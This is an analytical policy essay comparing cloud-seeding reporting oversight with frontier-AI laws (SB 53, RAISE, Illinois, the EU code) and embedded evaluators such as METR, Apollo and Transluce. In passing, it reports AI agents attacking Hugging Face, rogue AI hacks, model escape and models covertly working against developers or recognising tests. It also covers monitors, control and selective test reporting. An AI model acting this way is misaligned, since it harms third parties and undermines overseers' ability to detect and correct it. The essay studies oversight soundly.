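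NOAA told GAO that it was meeting its responsibilities. It accepted GAO's three recommendations: to write internal guidance for checking reports, improve the instructions on the forms, and regularly tell operators and states about the reporting requirement. But it asked GAO to make clear that NOAA oversees only the reporting of weather modification, not the activity itself. NOAA has a point, because the 1971 law doesn't let it license seeders or judge their results. But GAO had audited the reporting, so this point doesn't excuse the state of the database. In May 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

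### Colorado and Idaho

States can require more. Every state with recently reported seeding requires approval, such as a permit or licence, and a few others have banned seeding. Colorado requires operators to estimate how effective their seeding was, and also requires a separate evaluation from time to time. Idaho only requires operators to register with the state's agriculture department and file a log of their activities.

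Colorado's rule at least produces a figure that others can dispute. But a rule that requires only an estimate gives the operator wide latitude in choosing the figure, as the spread of Yorty and Cammans's eight Colorado results showed. A separate evaluator may also come from the same small industry, as Yorty and Cammans's company did.

Idaho's lighter rules did not stop it from hosting SNOWIE, but the scientists there relied on their own measurements, not on operators' reports.

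### What AI developers have to file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, goes further than the federal seeding law because it covers some results as well as activity. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

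A developer can satisfy these rules without giving a failure rate, the number of attacks it tried or where its test requests came from. One might report a refusal rate while another writes only that its safeguards performed well.

| Law | Main reports | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2026) | Framework, a report with each model, confidential summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue |
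| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | Same framework and model reports as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2027) | Framework, model reports, summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours | Independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |

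The last column matters most because it shows who might notice a false or empty report. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to review the incident reports that developers send it, but doesn't require anyone to check the public reports on new models.

New York's rules may improve California's reports too. The two states require identical frameworks and model reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's new office will be able to make rules. If the office required developers to state how many attacks they tried, they would probably include the same figure in their California reports.

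Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, but a developer that promises little can pass easily. Developers also choose and pay their own auditors, much as a cloud seeding sponsor hires an evaluator. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

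The European code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signing the code is one way to show that they comply. Under the act, the AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one that clearly lets a regulator check a vendor's figure for a safeguard by repeating the test.

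### What a developer may withhold, and what a false statement costs

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove information from what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but nobody in government routinely sees that version. A cloud seeder, by contrast, gives NOAA the full report, and the agency rather than the company decides what to withhold from the public. The European code also gives the AI Office the unredacted framework, even if the public gets only a summary.

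Redactions can remove much of an outside reviewer's evidence, even when the reviewer had good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Incident reports in California are confidential. The emergency office will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. Customers will be able to learn roughly how many serious incidents occurred but not whose models were involved.

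SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company in the top category. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million.

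California legislators weakened their draft by lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempting false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly analysis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider pattern where the strictest state bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

The good-faith exemption is sensible, because honest developers will sometimes get a risk wrong. But a ban on false statements makes vague statements safer than precise ones. A tester may be able to disprove a developer's claim that its filter stops 99 percent of attacks of a certain kind, but nobody can disprove a claim that its safeguards are "robust". A cloud seeder's claim of only a 5 percent gain is similarly hard to disprove.

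### Models and incidents outside the law

The 10^26 threshold was meant to pick out the most capable models, but it may already miss many of them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than that. The largest ones could still be above the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to do so for models below the threshold.

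Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, because only the developer knows exactly how much computing it used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had usually been too high. The legislature seems to have foreseen part of this problem. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered. NOAA has had no such duty, and it still uses forms from 1974 for solar geoengineering, in which people release particles to cool the planet. Anyone filing the forms has to provide a map of a control area, which doesn't exist if the target is the whole planet.

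The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. During drafting, legislators limited several categories to events that cause actual harm. A developer must report a model's escape from its control if the escape kills or injures someone. A break-in to another company's computers may not count if nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, unless the model deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

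### The first year of filings

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that the company released it without them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

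The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report. A critic of cloud seeding couldn't have done the same with NOAA's forms, because they don't require seeders to promise anything. But the dispute also depends heavily on the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* complains that developers write the standards others grade them by.

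Developers can also change those standards. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days, with a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. For each commitment that had materially changed, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn of the change.

In 64 percent of cases, a reader of the explanation would not have learned how the commitment had changed. In about half of these, the explanation mentioned the general kind of commitment but not the specific change. In the rest, 30 percent of the total, it gave no hint of the change. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, with a doubling of the pace as an example. A later version dropped the doubling, while the announcement described the company's capability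 levels as "sharpened".

Developers failed to fully explain 60 percent of the changes in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in those made afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. xAI published no explanation for its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. That is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement to publish a justification, although Zhu assessed individual commitments and the requirement applies to the framework as a whole.

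Zhu's figures need some care because AI models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did much of the classifying, and no second person repeated it independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an explanation was complete or only partial, but rarely about whether there was any hint of a change. This makes the 30 percent figure more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Zhu also found that 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to a little under half if the 173 new commitments are included in the total.

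A related California law, AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires developers to document the data they use to train their models but doesn't say how detailed the documentation must be. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's filing as short and general, with sentences such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models. A reader would learn little from either document about how the company trained any particular model.

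*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two people credited in the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the state's emergency office.

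### What GAO's findings suggest for AI reporting

First, these laws need a named checker with a duty to read the reports. NOAA could subpoena records and inspect premises but had no written guidance for reviewing a two-page form. California's attorney general can sue over a false report on a new model, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to look for one. The checker wouldn't have to read everything. GAO learned a great deal from about a tenth of the files, and a state could likewise pick a few claims at random from each developer's reports and ask for the evidence.

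A fixed format would also help. In GAO's sample, errors were far more common in initial reports, which require attachments, than in later reports, which have a box for every item. GAO cautions that the later reports also require less information, so the boxes may explain only part of the difference. An AI form could include boxes for the number of attacks, the number that succeeded, where the attacks came from, which safeguards were switched on, and who graded the answers. It would need regular updates to avoid becoming outdated, as NOAA's form has.

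Someone also has to look for reports that never arrived. Comparing two independent lists can show roughly how many are missing. Suppose a state's records list 40 seeding projects and the federal database lists 30, with 24 on both. The database contains 24 of the state's 40 projects, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all projects, the total is 30 / 0.6, or 50. The two lists cover 46 different projects, so four appear on neither. The true total is higher if operators that avoid one list tend to avoid the other.

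California could do something similar for AI incidents, because SB 53 lets members of the public report them and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But while the state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, reviewing the public's reports is optional, even though they are the most likely to reveal an incident that a developer did not report.

The case for penalties is weaker, because GAO did not recommend fines and could not test whether they would have improved the filings. Many of the problems it found were NOAA's own. Still, an operator that ignored the law for fifty years would have paid nothing, whatever the maximum fine. For AI, the size of the fine matters too. If breaking a promise in its framework let a developer release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $20 million, a $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if it were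 certain to be fined.

In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill with stronger rules for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Only Bonta can sue for penalties under SB 53, so developers will judge the new rules partly by how he enforces that law.

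## How outside evaluators get to see proprietary evidence

Critics of cloud seeding could usually work without the seeding company's consent. Governments own most of the gauges that measure rain and snow, and Rangno and Hobbs used published weather records to challenge the Climax results. Critics mainly needed the seeders to tell them which days they had seeded. Companies kept some information secret, such as the chemical recipes of their flares, but critics didn't need it to check whether more snow fell.

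An AI developer holds the equivalent of the gauges and the list. Its computers store the requests its filters blocked or missed, the versions it never released and the tests that went badly. They also store the model's internals, meaning the billions of numbers that make it up and the calculations it does with them. Outsiders see this evidence only when the developer lets them in or a law forces it to. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators into their offices, on terms that limit what the evaluators can learn and how much of it they can share.

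### What each kind of access can check

Anyone with an account can test the public product. Such a test can refute a claim of no errors, as the Stanford-led study of legal research tools did, and it can show that a particular attack works. When an attack fails, the tester usually can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. The tester also can't learn how often real attackers succeed, or how the company's unreleased models behave.

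A special interface solves some of these problems. Through it, the developer might supply a model with its filter switched off, an unreleased version, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An evaluator can then measure how much the filter adds, or read the chain of thought to check whether the model recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4.

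Even unlimited testing of a finished model does not show how the company trained it or uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for deception and was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. But its point about procedures is hard to dispute, because questioning a model cannot reveal whether staff read the alarms that a monitor raises.

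Logs and internal documents show how many times the developer ran a test before publishing a result. Suppose a safeguard fails 2 percent of the time and each test consists of 200 attacks. A single test has about a 9 percent chance of producing at most one failure, which is a failure rate of 0.5 percent or less. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the chance of reporting a rate that low rises to 61 percent. An evaluator can correct for this in a few minutes with all ten logs, but can't detect it from the published test alone.

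Documents are limited as evidence because the developer usually picks them. When the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it worked from five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's updated review. This material is enough to test the report's argument, but not to rule out other documents that weaken it.

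Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. METR's 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report drew on interviews with key staff. Interviews can reveal blind spots, but they are a poor way to establish numbers because people misremember and may not want to embarrass their team. It also matters who chooses the interviewees. Suppose five of 200 employees know about a problem and the company approves 20 people for interviews. Even if it picks them at random, there is a 59 percent chance that it will pick none of the five.

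An evaluator who works on site can follow a lead without filing a request for every step, and can compare the written procedure with what people normally do. This is the only kind of access that gives much evidence about daily practice. It can't prove that nothing is hidden, and it can weaken the evaluator's independence, because people who share an office for months tend to become friends.

### METR's desk at Anthropic

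In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with that access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

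*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's staff get company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

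An evaluator's right to object publicly to redactions matters more than it may seem. A company that can redact in silence can remove the damaging findings from a report without readers ever knowing. If the evaluator can say "we disagree with this cut", the company risks public criticism each time it redacts.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with several other organisations. The employee-like access it announced in October was for METR's team. A customer who reads that "independent evaluators" examined a Claude model would need to ask which evaluators, and what they were allowed to see.

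METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations and reported commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though it accepts free use of developers' models, which would otherwise be expensive. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder for any embedded evaluator to meet because it can't do the work without the company's models and documents.

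Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally, so no law stops it from taking the laptops back. If it did, METR could announce that it had lost access, which would embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement, but this protects METR only while the public is paying attention.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of most of them.

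Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

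Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire should count as a consultant to OpenAI, not as an outside check on it.

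The published terms are most detailed for Apollo Research and Transluce:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Covert behaviour by models, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Publication | Its own assessments, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
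| What the company may redact | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay can be sensible, for instance while the company fixes a weakness that attackers could use. But new models arrive every few months, so a long delay could keep a finding from customers until they had switched to a newer model.

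*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs, the material needed for regrading. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

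Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that is for internal use only, but it can't publish any results about it. Apollo Research argued in its essay that some of the most severe risks arise from models a company uses internally before release. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will reach people other than those who built the model.

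Apollo Research has a different restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team ignored a monitor's alarms for a month, Apollo has to find the alarms in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps unverified rumors out of published reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether the evidence it has most reason to dislike is published.

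Critics told NPR that all this falls well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make employees hesitate to report anything awkward.

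OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Much of that is fair for a first attempt, but OpenAI didn't address the complaint, which was about a promise it had made two months earlier.

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and supplies equipment and a workspace. The pilot's short duration may affect Transluce's independence more than money does. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the next assessment, which gives it a reason to please OpenAI. Some cloud seeders had a similar incentive when a good evaluation could bring a contract extension.

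### What the evaluators have found so far

OpenAI's new assessors have had little time to report. METR has been reviewing Anthropic for longer, and its reviews are the best evidence of what an evaluator can do with private material.

METR's May 2026 review concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence was a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. An outsider with only the public version could have raised some of these objections, but would have had trouble judging how much the argument depended on the survey.

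METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was literally defensible, but it gave readers a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's own staff had, and only someone with both versions could have noticed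 the difference.

The same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

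METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. That figure rests partly on an index combining scores from many tests, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The analyst's choices can change the answer at least as much as noise in the data, as the eight Colorado snow equations also showed on a smaller scale. METR published the range of results and said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

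Readers can't repeat much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a reader could take a careful evaluator's word for evidence that pointed clearly one way, but would want to see whether someone else might weigh ambiguous evidence differently.

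The terms reported in October limited redactions to narrow categories, but METR wrote in November that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the two reviews. This may be because work on the reviews began in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR's next report will be a better test of how narrow the categories are.

A British parliamentary committee has already tried to see the redacted material. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that some material shouldn't be published, but did not see why that should prevent a committee from reading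 it in private.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a joint public report, and the companies approved what confidential information it could disclose. A joint report makes it easier to see where one company's safeguards are unusually weak, if the companies let the evaluator disclose this.

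### Four levels of assurance

Auditors' access varies so much that "audited" could mean very different things. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They see some non-public information but must trust much of what the developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues considered this roughly the best existing practice when they wrote. AAL-2 requires more internal evidence and covers the whole company, including how it governs itself and what it does with unreleased models, so auditors rely less on the company's word.

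AAL-3 requires deeper, sustained access, so auditors have to take few important claims on trust. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and has to work even if the developer is actively trying to deceive the auditors, which would make it strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need methods that nobody has yet developed.

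On this scale, Transluce's six weeks with selected tests look like AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, since it covers incidents and practices across the company. Neither is near AAL-3. Half a person-year is not much time to check a large company's claims about itself, and neither arrangement has a way to detect a developer that keeps a second set of records.

The levels describe what the auditor can know, and the public may know much less. METR could reach AAL-2 on the speed of Anthropic's research and still be unable to show Parliament the evidence behind its conclusion. A published grade would be more useful if a second grade showed how much of the evidence readers can check.

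An audit also needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. This is the best argument against expecting too much from access. A cloud seeder who claimed 15 percent more snow at least gave Hill a number to recalculate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that the evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

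Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. It develops standards and argues for them, and doesn't plan to sell audits. It takes no money from the leading AI companies, though it has accepted donations from some of their current and former employees below executive level. Refusing company money removes the most obvious conflict of interest for a body that writes standards, but the rule would be harder to apply to auditors, because somebody has to pay them. Donations can support a few METR staff at one company but probably not regular audits of the whole industry. Developers will pay for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

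### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. Day to day, both groups sit among the staff, read internal records and ask about problems before the public hears of them.

Federal bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. American law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't refuse. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If the examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR can't compel anyone to answer a question, and the most it can do about an alarming finding is publish it.

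Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes from this that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away the only authority it has, and that it is socially too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

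Gyges is right about the authority, but the essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's reviews contain findings that a captive evaluator would probably have left out. An evaluator that says publicly that its host's report doesn't support the report's conclusion provides some check, though an unreliable one. The social ties are harder to dismiss because they tend to affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and a reader can't see that influence in the finished report.

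An evaluator's source of funding is an imperfect test of its independence. National banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, but their examiners can still be independent because no bank can stop paying after a bad report. In Wyoming, the state hired the evaluator of its seeding trial separately from the seeding company. METR, however, gets its access from the company it is evaluating.

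METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can tell the public a threshold may have been crossed, even if it can't show all the evidence. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so depositors learn little from them. Examiners' legal powers also don't guarantee results, because examiners have to use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve found in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

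In 2026, the EU's AI Office is the closest AI equivalent to a bank examiner because of its legal powers, but it does not station staff inside the companies.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Security should be the easiest reason for outsiders to accept for restricting access, since every evaluator with a copy of the most sensitive material gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR's security update of August 2026 described two near-misses that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security.

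METR also restricts what its own staff know. METR's account of its confidentiality rules (2026) describes six levels, from public to siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Working in a secure room in the developer's building, as evaluators do under OpenAI's arrangement, reduces the risk further because the evidence never leaves the company's computers. But the developer then controls the room, and an evaluator who uses only the developer's machines may have no private place to keep notes. Transluce has at least obtained permission to use some of its own tools.

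Protecting privacy requires similar precautions. Real conversations with a chatbot may contain medical details or a company's secrets, so a developer can't simply hand them over. It could remove names and let the evaluator read a random sample on site. The evaluator would leave with only counts, such as the number of harmful requests the filter missed. Someone has to check that no names remain, and even then a few conversations will identify their writers.

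Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason if one thinks the industry is already moving too fast. Byrne took it as a sign that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety. Anthropic's reason justifies keeping details of training out of a public report. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a second evaluator or a legislature that can keep them confidential, though some parliamentary committees have failed to do so.

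Evaluators can sometimes publish sensitive information in a less precise form instead of removing it. If the amount of computing used for a model is sensitive, the evaluator could set the first year's figure at 100 and publish later figures relative to it. Readers could then check a claim about growth without learning the actual amounts. Rivals would still learn something from the growth rate, so the company might object to that too.

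Where a redaction has to stay, the evaluator can at least say what is missing. METR does this in its table, and Transluce will do it in its list of refused requests. Transluce will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare evaluators' access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

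Redactions could also expire. Details of how a company trained a model may be very valuable to rivals in the month of its release but worth little two years later. The evaluator could publish a hash of the full report and deposit the report with a third party until then. The model would be long out of use by the time the report was released, but readers could check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well and decide how far to trust its next report.

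## What buyers, insurers, courts and regulators did with the findings

Even a complete and honest evaluation has no effect until somebody with money or legal power acts on it. In cloud seeding, the US government acted first, and it cut research. American funding for weather modification research fell from a peak of $20 million a year in the late 1970s to under $500,000 by 2003, according to the National Research Council. Yet at least 66 seeding programmes were running in ten states in 2001.

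### Why the research stopped and the seeding didn't

Federal agencies had paid for much of the research on cloud seeding, and GAO reports that inconclusive results led the government to cut that funding by the 1980s. Water districts, utilities and states paid for the seeding itself and decided separately whether to continue it. They received no federal money for it in 2001, so no federal official could end it by refusing a grant.

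The 2003 committee called this a paradox and explained it as a "catch-22". Past experiments had failed to prove an effect, which damaged the field's credibility. Funders lost interest, so scientists couldn't afford the work that would have made better evaluations possible.

The committee saw a lack of money as the main problem, which fairly describes the research budget but doesn't explain why American sponsors had mostly refused to leave some storms unseeded at random. A sponsor can do that without a national programme, and Israel's water agency paid for a seven-year trial itself. The committee was also recommending more research, which gave it a reason to focus on money.

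In 2005, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas introduced a bill to create a national research board and provide $10 million a year for ten years. Both sides at the November hearing wanted more research, and the Senate's commerce committee approved the bill a week later. In December, the president's science adviser, John Marburger, asked Hutchison to defer it while federal agencies discussed questions such as legal liability and foreign relations. The full Senate never voted on it, and later versions also failed. Buyers kept using cloud seeding without knowing whether it worked, so Congress probably felt little pressure to pay for research to find out.

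Some federal funding has since resumed. The National Science Foundation gave nearly $3.5 million to the 2017 Idaho experiment. In 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation gave $2.4 million to the Southern Nevada Water Authority, mostly to seed clouds in three states upstream and partly to learn how well seeding works.

### Israel stopped, Wyoming went on and Utah spent more

| | Israel | Wyoming | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
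| Who pays | National Water Authority | The state, with help from water users downstream | Mostly the state |
| Main evidence at the time | Randomised trial, 1.8% gain, could be zero | Randomised trial, 3% gain, could be zero | Operators' own evaluations, plus the Idaho experiment |
| Other water | Desalination since 2006 | Limited sales from reservoirs | Mostly conservation |
| Decision | Stopped | Continued | $12 million in 2023, plus $5 million a year |

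The Israel Water Authority paid for both the seeding and the trial, and decided what to do afterwards. Benjamini and colleagues cite desalination as an important reason for the trial, because it gave the Authority another source of water to compare with seeding. After the trial, the Authority's economists weighed the cost of seeding against the value of the expected rain.

The Authority concluded that the seeding cost more than the water was worth. Israel National News reported that a gain of 1.8 percent would add about 5 million cubic metres of water a year, and that stopping would save over 3 million shekels. If that saving is the whole cost, though, seeded water cost about 0.6 shekels per cubic metre, which looks cheap next to the price of about 1.45 shekels in a 2020 desalination contract.

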